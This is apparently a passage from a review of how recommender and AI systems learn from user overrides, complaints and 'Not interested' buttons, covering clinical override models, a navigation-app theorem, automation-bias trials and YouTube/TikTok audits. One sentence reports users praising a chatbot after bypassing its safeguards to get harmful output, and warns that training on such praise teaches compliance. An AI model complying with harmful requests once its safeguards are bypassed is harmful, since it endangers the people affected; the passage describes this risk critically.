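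In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison method with simulated users. A more expert language model improved each draft, and the learner trained on the pair. In a summarization task, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% when the learner trained on choices between two of its own drafts. Training still worked when over 35% of the "improvements" were worse than the drafts, but many of these mistakes came late in training, when the drafts had become hard to improve. Real users may make more damaging mistakes, and the simulated editor also defined what counted as a good summary.

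### Complaints to a chatbot

Data from real conversations have given mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for messages in which users rephrased a request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view, and trained two smaller models on them. These are the scores for one of their two sources of conversations, where higher is better:

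| Training data | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Harder requests, Vicuna | Harder requests, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved performance on short questions (the MT-Bench test) but reduced it on longer, more detailed requests (WildBench). With conversations from the other source, using the complaints helped only one of the two models on short questions and again hurt both on harder requests.

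A complaint may show what one user wanted without showing how to answer the request in general. For example, someone who asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis has added a requirement. If a model is then trained to answer the original request with the labelled chart, it learns to guess at unstated requirements. The researchers suggest that this could make it follow detailed instructions less closely, which would explain the lower scores on WildBench.

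Users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request after they had bypassed its safeguards. The praise showed that they had got what they wanted, but a developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would train the model to comply with such requests.

### Five reasons for one override

Singh and colleagues try to separate the facts that an override could be about. Their main example is a system that recommends starting a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions. A clinician overrides the recommendation. The framework lists five possible reasons, and each calls for a different response:

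| Reason | Example | What the developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said they don't take their tablets, which isn't in the record | The information the system has about patients |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The system's estimate of which treatment is best |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug during this visit | Nothing |
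| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | The information the system has about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug and refers the patient to a specialist | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

Only the judgment override is direct evidence that the system ranked the treatments wrongly. Clinicians don't usually state their reasons, so the system has to infer them from what the clinician did instead, how that clinician has responded before, and how others respond in similar cases. How the clinic is paid matters too, because a clinic that earns money from each visit has a reason to prefer referrals.

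The framework mainly addresses suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct but difficult recommendations because less skilled clinicians keep overriding them. In an illustrative example, experienced doctors override the SGLT2 recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. A system that pooled all the responses would calculate an override rate of 55% and start to lower its confidence in the recommendation. Singh and colleagues instead treat the 15% as evidence about the drug and the rise from 15% to 80% as evidence about skill.

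To do this, they weight each response by the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, κ, which runs from 0 to 1:

weight = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>κ

In another of the paper's examples, 70% of clinicians have a skill of about 0.2 and override a correct recommendation, while the skilled 30% accept it. If the skilled group has a κ of 0.9 and both β's are 1, the overrides have a total weight of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 and the acceptances only 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57, so the system would still suppress the recommendation. Raising β<sub>1</sub> to 5 changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.65, and the acceptances then outweigh the overrides. The correction therefore works only if skill is weighted heavily enough, and the framework doesn't include a threshold for that weight.

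The framework also has trouble explaining why unskilled clinicians override so often. It gives the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative as

σ(weight × [value of the alternative − value of the recommendation])

If the recommendation is better, the bracket is negative and the probability is below 50% for everyone. Low skill makes choices more random in this formula, but it can't lead 80% of a group to avoid the better treatment. To produce that result, the formula would need an additional term for how difficult or risky the treatment seems to the clinician.

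Estimating skill is a more serious problem because the system scores clinicians by how well its current model of the best treatment predicts their choices. If that model is wrong, an expert who keeps overriding it looks unskilled, and the system gives her corrections less weight. The early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations looks skilled because her choices are easy to predict. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' later outcomes. But doctors may refer sicker patients more often, so a simple comparison could make referral look harmful even where it helped. The check therefore needs careful causal analysis, and some outcomes never reach the system because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere.

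Skilled clinicians can also treat some groups of patients worse than others, or share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Their company, Altitude, developed the framework while working on a single live deployment and has not yet reported whether the framework's predictions hold. Mistakes in the weighting could be hard to find later, because once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation.

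## Why users stop overriding and learning stalls

Users can also stop overriding a recommendation that the system is still making. As advice improves, users have less reason to reject it, so a system that learns from rejections can run out of new data before it has finished learning. Komiyama and Noda prove that this happens in a simple model of a navigation app, even though every driver in the model is an expert who chooses sensibly.

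### What the driver knows and what the app knows

Drivers arrive one at a time, and each chooses between two roads, say a hill road and a main road. The main road is always worth 0. The hill road is worth

xθ + z

Here θ is how good the hill road is in itself, including its bends and rockfalls. Local drivers know θ exactly, while the app starts with only the range −1 to 1 for it. The traffic term z is positive when the hill road is emptier, and only the app has access to it. The driver and the app both have access to x, which measures how much the roads' permanent features matter for this trip. Both x and z vary from trip to trip, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The app only ever gets data on which road the driver took, not on how the trip went.

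The app keeps a range of possible values for θ and uses the midpoint, m, as its estimate. It recommends the hill road if xm + z is positive and the main road otherwise. Drivers know this rule, so they can infer something about the traffic from the recommendation. They work out the average z given the recommendation, add xθ, and take the hill road if the total is positive.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and the first trip has an extreme value of x = 4. The midpoint of the app's range for θ is 0, so it goes by traffic alone and recommends the main road. From this the driver infers an average z of −0.8. But xθ is 1.2, so the hill road still looks better by 0.4 and the driver overrides. Only a driver with 4θ above 0.8 would do that, so the app can narrow its range from [−1, 1] to [0.2, 1]. Komiyama and Noda prove that an override always cuts the range by more than half, while following the recommendation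 always leaves more than half of it.

The app can also learn when a driver follows a recommendation. If it recommends the main road on a later trip with x = 2.3, and the driver takes it, then θ must be below 0.8, because a driver with a higher θ would have overridden. In the researchers' simulations, the app learned something from followed recommendations more often than from overrides, but it learned more in total from overrides.

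### Why a fairly accurate app learns nothing

The app's range for θ now runs from 0.2 to 0.8, with a midpoint of 0.5. On an ordinary trip with x = 1, it recommends the hill road if z is above −0.5. This is how the hill road looks to drivers after each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Average z the driver infers | Hill road's value if θ = 0.2 | If θ = 0.3 | If θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road | +0.51 | +0.71 | +0.81 | +1.31 |
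| Main road | −1.14 | −0.94 | −0.84 | −0.34 |

Every driver follows either recommendation, whatever the value of θ within the range. The app could predict this, so the driver's choice provides no information about θ, and repeating trips like this one would not narrow the range, however many there were.

With θ at 0.3, the hill road is worse whenever z is below −0.3, but the app recommends it down to z = −0.5, so it still picks the wrong road on 7% of these trips. Drivers are being reasonable when they follow it, because a recommendation of the hill road is right 89% of the time and they can't see the traffic that would identify the exceptions.

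Only a trip on which the roads' permanent features matter much more could reveal anything, and the trip has to be more extreme as the range narrows. For ranges centred on 0.5, the numbers work out as follows:

| App's range for θ | Size of x needed | Share of trips that extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 2.95 | 0.3% |
| 0.425 to 0.575 | 4.6 | 0.0005% |

For narrow ranges, the x² that a trip needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/w, where w is the width of the range. The normal distribution falls off as e<sup>−x²/2</sup>, so the chance of such a trip shrinks exponentially in 1/w. Komiyama and Noda prove that once the range is narrow enough, the chance that the next driver changes it is at most

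e<sup>−C/w</sup>

for some constant C.

Their first theorem turns this into a statement about losses. A driver's loss is the difference between the value of the road taken and the value of the better one. If the app's estimate is off by d, it recommends the wrong road with a probability proportional to d, and each mistake has a cost proportional to d, so the average loss per driver is proportional to d². Now suppose there are T drivers and w has shrunk to C/(2 log T). The chance of an update is then at most 1/T² per driver, so the range will probably never change again. An error of about 1/log T persists, and each remaining driver loses about 1/(log T)² on average. Allowing for the chance that the app gets stuck in this way, the expected total loss is at least

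T / f(T)

where f grows no faster than a power of log T. The total is therefore nearly proportional to the number of drivers, as if the app had almost stopped learning.

### Letting the app abstain

As a remedy, Komiyama and Noda propose a third message, which tells the driver that the roads look about equal. The app displays it when xm + z is between −ε and ε, and recommends a road otherwise. In their simulation ε is a quarter of the width of the range, which is 0.15 in this example.

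On an ordinary trip, the message then appears when z is between −0.65 and −0.35, or about 11% of the time. The driver infers that z is about −0.5 and takes the hill road only if θ is above 0.5. With θ at 0.3, the driver takes the main road, and the app narrows its range for θ to between 0.2 and 0.5. The driver's response to the next such message would show whether θ is above or below 0.35.

Abstaining doesn't hurt this driver. When z is between −0.65 and −0.35, the main road is better, and the driver takes it. Under the original rule, the app would have recommended the hill road for about half of those trips.

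The second main theorem bounds the expected total loss by a constant, however many drivers there are, if ε is proportional to w. The message appears with a probability proportional to w. Each time it appears, the range has at least a fixed chance of shrinking to five-sixths of its width or less. About 1/w drivers therefore pass between such reductions, and each loses about w², so the loss over the whole stage is about w. The loss over the next stage is at most five-sixths as large, and 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … adds up to 6, so the total over all stages is at most about six times the loss in the first.

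Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 drivers, averaging over 5,000 runs:

| How the app advises | Average total loss |
|---|---|
| Always recommends the road that looks better | 11.82 |
| Uses whichever two-message rule is best for the current driver | 12.37 |
| Learns θ as fast as it can, then recommends the road that looks better | 3.23 |
| Recommends a road or says they are about equal | 0.127 |

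Abstaining reduced the loss by 99% compared with always recommending. The app designed to learn as fast as possible did learn faster, but it withheld useful advice from early drivers even when one road was clearly better for them. An app that abstains relies on drivers' help only when a wrong choice would do little harm.

The 99% is a share of a small amount. A loss of 11.82 over 10,000 drivers is about 0.001 per driver, while the traffic term alone typically varies by 1. For most apps, the case for abstaining therefore depends on having very many users, or on mistakes that are worse than the model allows, such as sending a driver under a rockfall.

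Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice as a way to improve people's decisions, rather than to learn from them. They asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break their release terms. In most versions, participants first gave their own estimate, and a trained policy or some other rule then determined whether they saw an algorithm's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.719 with no advice, 0.770 when they always saw the algorithm's estimate, and 0.781 when the trained policy showed it only where it was likely to help. Showing it at random gave 0.755. Withholding advice can therefore improve decisions slightly, but only if the system judges well when to withhold it. Asking for people's estimates first also helps with learning, because the system gets an estimate from each person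 that its advice on that case hasn't influenced.

### How far the model's assumptions hold

The app's range can only narrow, so the results depend on drivers never getting θ wrong. Suppose a visitor sees the "about equal" message and picks the hill road at random. The app would narrow its range for θ to between 0.5 and 0.8, and later answers from locals could lower its estimate only to 0.5, even if θ were 0.3. If 5% of answers were mistaken, ten in a row would be right only 60% of the time. Komiyama and Noda suggest learning only from people who live locally and drive often. A real app would also have to treat each choice as uncertain evidence, which would slow its learning.

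Drivers must also know how the app chooses its recommendation and correctly infer the traffic from it, which few real drivers could do. Someone who underrates the app will override it more often, which gives the app more data but leads it to infer the wrong reason for the overrides.

θ is fixed in the model, but roads change. Suppose a rockfall lowers θ from 0.3 to −0.4 while the app's range is still 0.2 to 0.8. After a recommendation of the hill road, it seems to be worth −0.4 + 0.51 = 0.11, so local drivers still follow. The app is now wrong on 35% of ordinary trips and nobody overrides it. If θ fell to −0.6, drivers would start rejecting the hill road. Overrides can therefore reveal a drastic change but miss a large one. The "about equal" message wouldn't fully solve this either, because drivers' answers could lower the estimate only to 0.2, the bottom of the old range.

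In a recommendation feed, θ would stand for a viewer's taste, which the recommendations may change. The model excludes such changes, so its guarantee of bounded losses doesn't apply to a feed that changes what its viewers like.

Komiyama and Noda also note that updates may not be exponentially rare if extreme trips are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if the chance that x exceeds some size k fell only as 1/k², about 5% of trips would be extreme enough for the narrowest range in the table, instead of 0.0005%. But drivers on those trips would reveal something only if the app recommended the road that its estimate of θ counts against, which also takes extreme traffic and happens about 1% of the time when x is 4.6. More varied trips would therefore help the app learn, but perhaps not by much.

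### Following advice that users could have rejected

The drivers in the model follow recommendations because it is their best choice. People also accept automated advice even when they have evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Urging people to be more critical might reduce automation bias, but it would make the model's drivers worse off.

A few correct recommendations may be enough to produce automation bias, even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram, the very experienced ones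 rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Training people to check AI output doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

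Many of these physicians must still have rejected or ignored the bad advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians were right in about 62% of those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it compared bad advice only with good advice, not with no AI advice.

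Other experiments did include an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below what it was without advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, people who saw wrong suggestions also made more errors than those who saw no suggestions. When the AI's answer came without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and lay participants on 76%.

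The size of the problem in everyday work is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't had all tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine had paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake. Professionals may therefore follow automated advice less readily than people in online experiments do, although the mammogram results show that they sometimes follow it far too readily.

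Telling users how reliable each recommendation is may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like the "about equal" message, the rating shows users when their own judgment is most needed, but it works only if the other models don't share the first one's mistakes.

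### Recommendations that disappear

If users follow a recommendation blindly, the system keeps making it and could still detect its mistake. The system loses that chance when overrides lead it to drop a recommendation, which is another case of selective labels.

Suppose users would accept an item half the time, and the system drops any item that gets fewer than 4 acceptances in its first 10 showings. The chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 acceptances is

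(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 17%

so the system loses about one in six such items for good. The log even seems to justify the decision, because the items it drops this way have an average recorded acceptance rate of 26%. No later data can correct that figure. The opposite mistake is easier to fix, since a poor item that passes the test stays in use and keeps collecting rejections.

A longer trial reduces the risk. If the system waited for 100 showings and required 40 acceptances, it would lose only about 2% of these items, but it would show every bad item 100 times. Checking again after each further showing would increase the risk, because an item that passed at first could still fail after an unlucky run later.

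The same thing can happen without a fixed cutoff, in a system that simply recommends whichever option has the highest acceptance rate so far. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe the classic example, in which the system begins by trying each of two options once. If users accept the better option 60% of the time and the other 50%, there is a 20% chance that the first user rejects the better option and the second accepts the worse one. The better option's acceptance rate is then 0, and the other's will always stay above 0 because it has been accepted once, so the system never tries the better option again.

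If the better option gets ten trials, the chance that all ten end in rejection is one in 10,000, so this accident soon becomes too rare to matter. But the better option can also fall slightly behind and never get the chance to catch up. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), Banihashem and colleagues prove lower bounds on the chance that all but a few people end up with the worse option, and report that this chance remains substantial even after many initial trials. They also show that it doesn't disappear if each user makes several choices in a row and experiments a little for their own benefit. People stop experimenting once an option looks unlikely to benefit them within their own few attempts, even if the information would help everyone who comes later.

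Permanent loss isn't inevitable. Banihashem and colleagues cite results showing that always picking the option that looks best can work well if users differ enough from one another, or if there are very many nearly ideal options. A video that looks like a poor choice for most viewers may still be the top choice for a few, and their responses keep giving the system evidence about it. Permanent loss is most likely when the system judges an option the same way for everyone, such as a treatment that it withdraws from a whole clinic. Singh and colleagues think suppression bias is also likely to affect AI assistants trained on people's ratings. They give no measurements, but the risk is plausible wherever raters dislike good answers that they find hard to use.

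### What a falling override rate can mean

Fewer overrides may not mean better recommendations. Komiyama and Noda warn against measuring performance by how often people follow recommendations, because users may follow blindly even when the advice ignores what they know. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that acceptance and reliance often don't show when clinical AI is useful.

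A fall may mean that the advice has improved, that users now trust it blindly, that they have given up correcting it, or that the system has stopped making the recommendations they used to reject. Take the earlier example of users who overrode 30 of 50 bad recommendations and 5 of 50 good ones, an overall rate of 35%. Each change below brings the rate down to 20%:

| What changed | Good recommendations shown | Bad recommendations shown | Overrides of good and bad ones | Bad ones followed |
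|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 5 and 30 | 20 |
| Better advice | 80 | 20 | 8 and 12 | 8 |
| Blind trust or resignation | 50 | 50 | 3 and 17 | 33 |
| Suppression | 40 | 20 | 0 and 12 | 8 |

In the blind trust and resignation cases, users follow 33 bad recommendations instead of 20, while the company's chart shows an improvement. In the suppression case, the system has dropped 30 bad recommendations and 10 good ones that users found difficult. Its log looks even better than the log from improved advice because users no longer override any good recommendations.

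A company can plant some wrong recommendations where mistakes are harmless to test whether users are overriding less because the advice has improved or because they scrutinize it less. If users override these as often as before, their scrutiny hasn't weakened. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this check is needed. Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

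Noti and Chen also found that participants accepted 31% of the algorithm's estimates when they always saw them, but 68% when the estimates appeared at random times, although the algorithm was equally accurate. Perhaps participants took an estimate's appearance as a sign that they needed help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A redesign that hides the "not interested" button behind a menu could therefore reduce overrides without improving the recommendations.

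Asking people to decide before they see the advice gives more detail. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first decisions to separate people who rightly keep their answer from those who abandon it for a wrong one, and people who rightly accept a correction from those who refuse it. If a person's first decision matches the advice, the method can't show whether they relied on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and the rate of switching to wrong advice was below 10% in both groups. But the method can change the behavior it measures, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than they would in normal use.

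The company can't tell blind trust from resignation by looking at users' first decisions, because in both cases users disagree at first and then go along with the system. It could ask users privately whether they still disagree, or show a random group that their overrides have an effect. If users in that group start overriding again, and mostly reject bad recommendations, they had probably given up on being heard.

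None of these checks would detect suppression if they covered only the recommendations the system still makes. To detect it, the company would have to keep a list of the recommendations it has dropped and show a random sample of them again, preferably to users who didn't reject them the first time. Luo and colleagues think their sleep-reminder campaign did something like this by accident.

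## Tests of the controls that platforms give users

Overrides can also fail because the platform does too little with them. YouTube doesn't publish how its software responds when a user presses "Not interested", so outside researchers test such buttons by pressing them and recording what the platform recommends next.

### Two audits of YouTube

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the largest test and reported it in its *Quantitative study*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no extra button. The analysis covered 22,722 people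 between December 2021 and June 2022, but only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each on average.

In *Does this button work?*, Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of rejected and recommended videos. Compared with a dummy button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

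Most of the pairs used to calculate these percentages were not randomly sampled, and bad recommendations were much more common among them than on YouTube as a whole. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all recommendations to the dummy-button group were bad. If the same percentages applied to all recommendations, "Not interested" would reduce bad recommendations from 23 per thousand to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" would reduce them to 13.

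YouTube objected to Mozilla's definition of similarity. The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* (2022) reports YouTube's reply that its controls apply to particular videos and channels, not whole topics, because filtering out topics could create echo chambers. On this view, recommending a horror compilation from a different channel is not a failure. But "Don't recommend channel" didn't fully block the rejected channels either. They still made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the dummy-button group. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had since watched the rejected channel again.

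Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result for "Not interested". In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or right-wing US politics. Each account then tried to remove the topic with a single method, repeated up to 40 times. They recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before and after these attempts.

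"Not interested" reduced the topic's share of the homepage by an average of 88%. Across five accounts, antitheism fell from 21 of 50 recommendations (42%) to 1 of 50 (2%). "Don't recommend channel" reduced the topic's share by an average of 49%. It removed nearly all recommendations from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic remained. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

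The two audits measured different things:

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Homepage and sidebar combined | Homepage only, for the 88% figure |
| What counted as unwanted | Any video too similar to the rejected one | Any channel on the assigned topic |
| Users | Volunteers who rejected about five videos each and otherwise used YouTube as they liked | Automated accounts that used one method up to 40 times and had stopped watching the topic |
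| Outcome | Share of all later recommendations, over a period of up to nearly seven months | Share of the top ten, straight after the last attempt |

Part of the gap comes from where the recommendations appear. Mozilla also found that the controls worked slightly better on YouTube's homepage than in the sidebar, where the video currently playing is a strong clue to what to show next.

Repetition may explain more of the difference between the two results. If each press removed 11% of the remaining videos on a topic, 18 presses would remove 88%. Neither audit measured the effect of each press, so this only shows how both results could be right. Mozilla also concedes that participants' later viewing may have given YouTube good reason to recommend similar videos. The automated accounts gave it no such reason. The experiment with those accounts is good evidence that pressing the button repeatedly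 can clear a topic from the homepage, but the researchers didn't check whether the topic came back later.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 US adults who used YouTube, and estimated that 44% of such users didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. People who had used it to remove unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla also found "Don't recommend channel" more effective, but in the tests with automated accounts "Not interested" worked better. Perhaps real users rarely press "Not interested" often enough to clear a topic, or perhaps they find it easier to notice that a channel has gone.

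### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens when a user's behaviour changes again after a rejection. They ran TikTok's app on simulated phones and copied an account by recording the data that the app sent about its viewing, then sending the same data from new accounts. The copies started with identical histories, so the researchers could compare what happened when they behaved differently.

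The experiment covered three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with five runs per topic and three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed and skipped the others. The topic soon made up 38% to 45% of the feed. For accounts that skipped everything, the figure was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two topics.

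In the second phase, some copies skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". A preliminary test with cooking also included copies that kept watching as before. Cooking made up 30.5% of their feeds, compared with 16% for the copies that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for an account with no interests. In 10 of the 15 runs in the main experiment, pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did.

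In the third phase, one copy of each kind went back to watching the topic, while its twin continued to skip or reject it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the first copy then got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
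| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These relapses all happened within 200 videos. *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, published in Northeastern Global News by the researchers' university, says rejected topics may begin to return within minutes. The test for a relapse was also strict. If the twin saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other copy had to see about 25 to count as a relapse, so the topic may have partly returned in some of the other runs.

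However, when the accounts stopped pressing the button, they also started watching the topic again, which gave TikTok new evidence of interest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the effect of a rejection fades on its own. The researchers could test this by rejecting a topic, leaving the account alone for some weeks, and then fetching its next 200 recommendations with a technique they used to check their copies, which doesn't report any viewing to TikTok.

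Tests with automated accounts also can't measure how often real people go back to a topic they have rejected. The accounts in this audit had one interest each, reacted to every video they identified as on-topic, and never liked a video or followed anyone. A person would be less consistent, but might also find something else to watch, which could push the unwanted topic out faster. These tests also can't measure whether a user would tolerate the videos that remain. A feed with 4.75% cooking contains nine or ten cooking videos in every 200. That is probably tolerable, but the same number of fitness videos might not be for someone with an eating disorder. Kaplan and colleagues therefore say that their results don't contradict users who found the button useless.

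### When people watch what they reject

Someone who watches a betting video to the end and then presses "Not Interested" sends the system conflicting signals. They may have watched out of a habit they are trying to break, or just to see how the video ends. They may have pressed the button because they object to betting, or only to that video. Later behaviour is just as ambiguous, since a person who returns to cooking videos after rejecting them may have given in to temptation or changed their mind. The system needs a way to weight each of these signals.

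Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, a paper by TikTok engineers, say that recommendation algorithms tend to give more weight to positive signals because negative ones are scarce. For a simplified example, suppose a feed scores each video as

chance of finishing − w × chance of pressing "Not Interested"

where w is the weight given to objections. For one user, the system's predictions might be:

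| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of pressing | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 60% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gardening | 40% | 0.1% | 0.395 | 0.38 |

Gardening ranks first only if an objection counts more than ten times as much as a finished video. If half of the people who object don't know about the button, the predicted chances of a press fall by half, and a press has to count more than 20 times as much as a finished video. A platform that makes the button hard to find therefore has to give each press more weight to get the same ranking.

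Yu and colleagues' remedy is a short survey in the TikTok feed that asks some users whether they liked a video or found it inappropriate. A model learns to predict the answers. Because some people answer more readily than others, the engineers weight each answer by one divided by the estimated probability of getting it. An answer from someone who responds to one survey in ten therefore counts five times as much as one from someone who responds to half of them. Adding the predictions to the ranking score reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These improvements are small, but they are more convincing than a better survey score would be, because the model wasn't trained on reports or dislikes.

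### The effort of steering a feed

Users can also steer a feed by refusing to watch what they don't want, but this is hard if the unwanted videos are tempting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to start a video and whose impulsive side determines how long they watch. The model has two kinds of video. Everyone watches the tempting kind for longer, but some users get more value from the other kind. The system tries to maximise watch time, and it infers what kind of user it is serving from each decision to start or refuse a video.

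Suppose a tempting video is worth 9 to the user and a better one is worth 10. Most other users prefer the tempting kind, so the system shows it by default. The user gives up 9 by refusing one. In the simplest case, the system can identify the user's preference from a single refusal, because people who prefer tempting videos never refuse them. Each later video is then worth 10 instead of 9, so the user makes up the loss after nine more videos.

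Shirali describes how far ahead users look with a discount factor γ, which means that each video counts γ times as much as the one before it. Their horizon is 1/(1 − γ) videos. Refusing is worthwhile only if

1/(1 − γ) > r<sub>b</sub> / (r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)

where r<sub>a</sub> is the value of a tempting video and r<sub>b</sub> the value of a better one. In the example, the horizon has to exceed 10 videos. If the tempting video were worth only 5, it would have to exceed 2, and if it were worth 9.5, it would have to exceed 20. Users with a shorter horizon watch whatever the system offers, so it keeps offering the tempting kind.

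This horizon measures how far ahead the user has to plan, not how many videos the user has to refuse. A real system would probably need more than one refusal before the feed improved. If it needed five in a row, the user in the example would first give up 45 points of value and, by the same reasoning, would have to plan about 48 videos ahead.

In the model, the burden of refusing videos falls on people with minority tastes. If enough users would refuse tempting videos, the system starts by recommending the better kind, so users don't have to refuse them.

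A button that takes a little effort to press reduces the burden. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, and people watch tempting videos for twice as long as better ones. The user can press the button whenever a tempting video appears but still watch about half of these videos. Each tempting video is then worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 on average, so the user gives up 5 instead of 9, and the required horizon falls from 10 to 6. The user can't watch all of them, because the system would then get more watch time by continuing to show them, even with accurate information about the user's preferences.

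TikTok's button worked better than this in the audit. The accounts watched the cooking videos before rejecting them, yet cooking nearly disappeared from their feeds. A system that maximised only watch time would have kept showing cooking videos. TikTok may weight button presses separately, or its models may have learned that people who press the button tend to watch less later.

The model leaves out much of what makes steering hard. It assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and stick to a strategy, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the system already knows how each type of user behaves. Shirali doesn't test the model on real users, so the formula shows what the burden depends on but not how large it is on any platform.

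### Interest lists and requests in plain language

Some platforms now let users state their interests directly. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the Your Algorithm feature, which shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them add topics or ask for more or less of a topic. Instagram launched it for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and had extended it to the whole app by June 2026. Tubefilter (2025) reports that X and YouTube had already introduced AI tools for steering recommendations. TikTok has added topic settings and AI-powered keyword filters, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*.

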